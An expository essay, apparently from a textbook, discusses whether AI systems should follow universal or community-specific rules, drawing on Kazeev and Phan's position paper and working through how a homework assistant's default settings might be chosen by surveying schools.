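Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should meet the same basic standards everywhere, even where most people prefer something else. Under their proposal, an AI would try to be as competent as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. It could adapt its language, its manners and its advice on real trade-offs, such as the one between individual ambition and family duty. But it could not help with bribery, even where bribery is normal.

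This leaves considerable room for local choice, but if one community allows a harmful use, people can go there for it, so local rules may in practice become an any-permission rule. How much this matters depends on who bears the harm. Someone who joins an AI art forum to post AI art is using local variety as intended. Someone who looks for the forum with the loosest rule on biological weapons endangers everyone, which is why that rule belongs in the floor. Even with uniform rules, a service still faces pressure from competitors. Kazeev and Phan accept that people would discard an assistant that scolded them for requesting a sales pitch.

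Small communities may also lack the expertise to set good rules. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum can't be expected to evaluate AI security, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that community-led AI projects still have to deal with safety, quality control and maintenance. A tested default lets small communities keep most settings and change only the ones they know about. The former prisoners who wanted legal advice before contact with a parole officer, for example, understood the risk of that contact better than most AI developers would.

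The strongest argument is that a community's majority may harm its own minorities. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month and about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. They also note that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. An AI that followed local majorities could help people mistreat children or gay people, who may have no say in the rules and no way to leave.

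This is a good reason for outside protection, but Kazeev and Phan's floor may not provide it. Corporal punishment at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions. An honest and accurate AI would tell a parent about the harms of hitting a child, but could still suggest how to do it. Kazeev and Phan could reply that competent advice must lead to good outcomes, but they also let users' goals determine which outcomes count. A platform that wants to protect children should explicitly forbid its AI to help anyone hit them.

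Critics also object that values like accuracy and honesty reflect a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence comes from a tradition, but argue that these standards can be checked against something other than popularity. A claim about vaccines is accurate or inaccurate whatever the public believes. This argument is persuasive for facts, but it doesn't establish which harms are serious enough to override a community's choice.

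Local preferences may also be less objectionable than local behaviour suggests. Kazeev and Phan report that roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly got jobs through personal connections. But these respondents may rely on connections because they have no alternative, and might well vote for an AI that refused to help with favouritism. Platforms should ask communities what rules they want instead of inferring them from what people do.

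Finally, many versions are harder to test than one. If each of 50 versions independently has a 1% chance of a serious hidden flaw, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 39%. A single version has only a 1% chance, but its flaw would affect everyone. If the 50 versions have equal numbers of users, the expected number of people affected is the same. Variety therefore makes failures more frequent but smaller, which helps if developers can learn from one before it spreads. They still need to test every version against the common floor, because a local setting might weaken it, and a short menu of settings keeps that testing manageable.

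### Redesigning a homework assistant's default

Suppose a company supplies a homework assistant to 300 schools and colleges. The assistant can give only hints, give a full answer after the student has tried the problem, or give a full answer on request. The default is hints only because a few early customers insisted on it. 240 institutions use that setting, which looks like 80% support, but 180 of them have never opened the settings page.

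The company asks 90 randomly selected institutions what they want, without showing them the default. It samples 30 of each type because a seven-year-old learning to add and an adult revising accountancy probably need different help.

| Institution | Hints only | Full answer after an attempt | Full answer on request | New default (the median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 21 | 8 | 1 | Hints only |
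| Secondary schools | 8 | 17 | 5 | After an attempt |
| Adult colleges | 3 | 9 | 18 | On request |

The median answer is "after an attempt", but only 34 institutions chose that. Separate defaults match 56 of the 90 answers. The samples are small, so the company shouldn't divide them further by subject or region without asking more institutions.

Before adopting these defaults, the company checks how they interact with other settings. If the assistant accepts "don't know" as an attempt, secondary pupils can still get full answers on request. The company therefore requires them to show some working, with exceptions for pupils whose disabilities make this difficult. It also sets a short list of rules that no school can switch off. For example, the assistant always tells pupils who mention suicide where to get help, and never explains how to make a nerve agent, even for chemistry homework.

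Teachers can override the default for a class or a single assignment. The settings page shows them what similar institutions chose and why, so a secondary teacher who prefers hints can see that eight of the 30 schools in the sample preferred them too. Pupils can't change the setting. They can open another chatbot at home, but they could also do that if every school used the same rule.

The schools' preferences don't show which setting helps pupils learn. The company could randomly assign some willing secondary classes to hints only and others to answers after an attempt, then test all the pupils without the assistant. It would publish the results beside the schools' choices, because pupils and teachers may like a setting that teaches less.

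The defaults expire at the end of the school year. The company then asks a new random sample, again without showing the current default, and changes a default if at least 55% of that type of institution want it stricter or at least 55% want it looser. Schools that have chosen their own setting keep it, and the rest get a notice before the new default takes effect.
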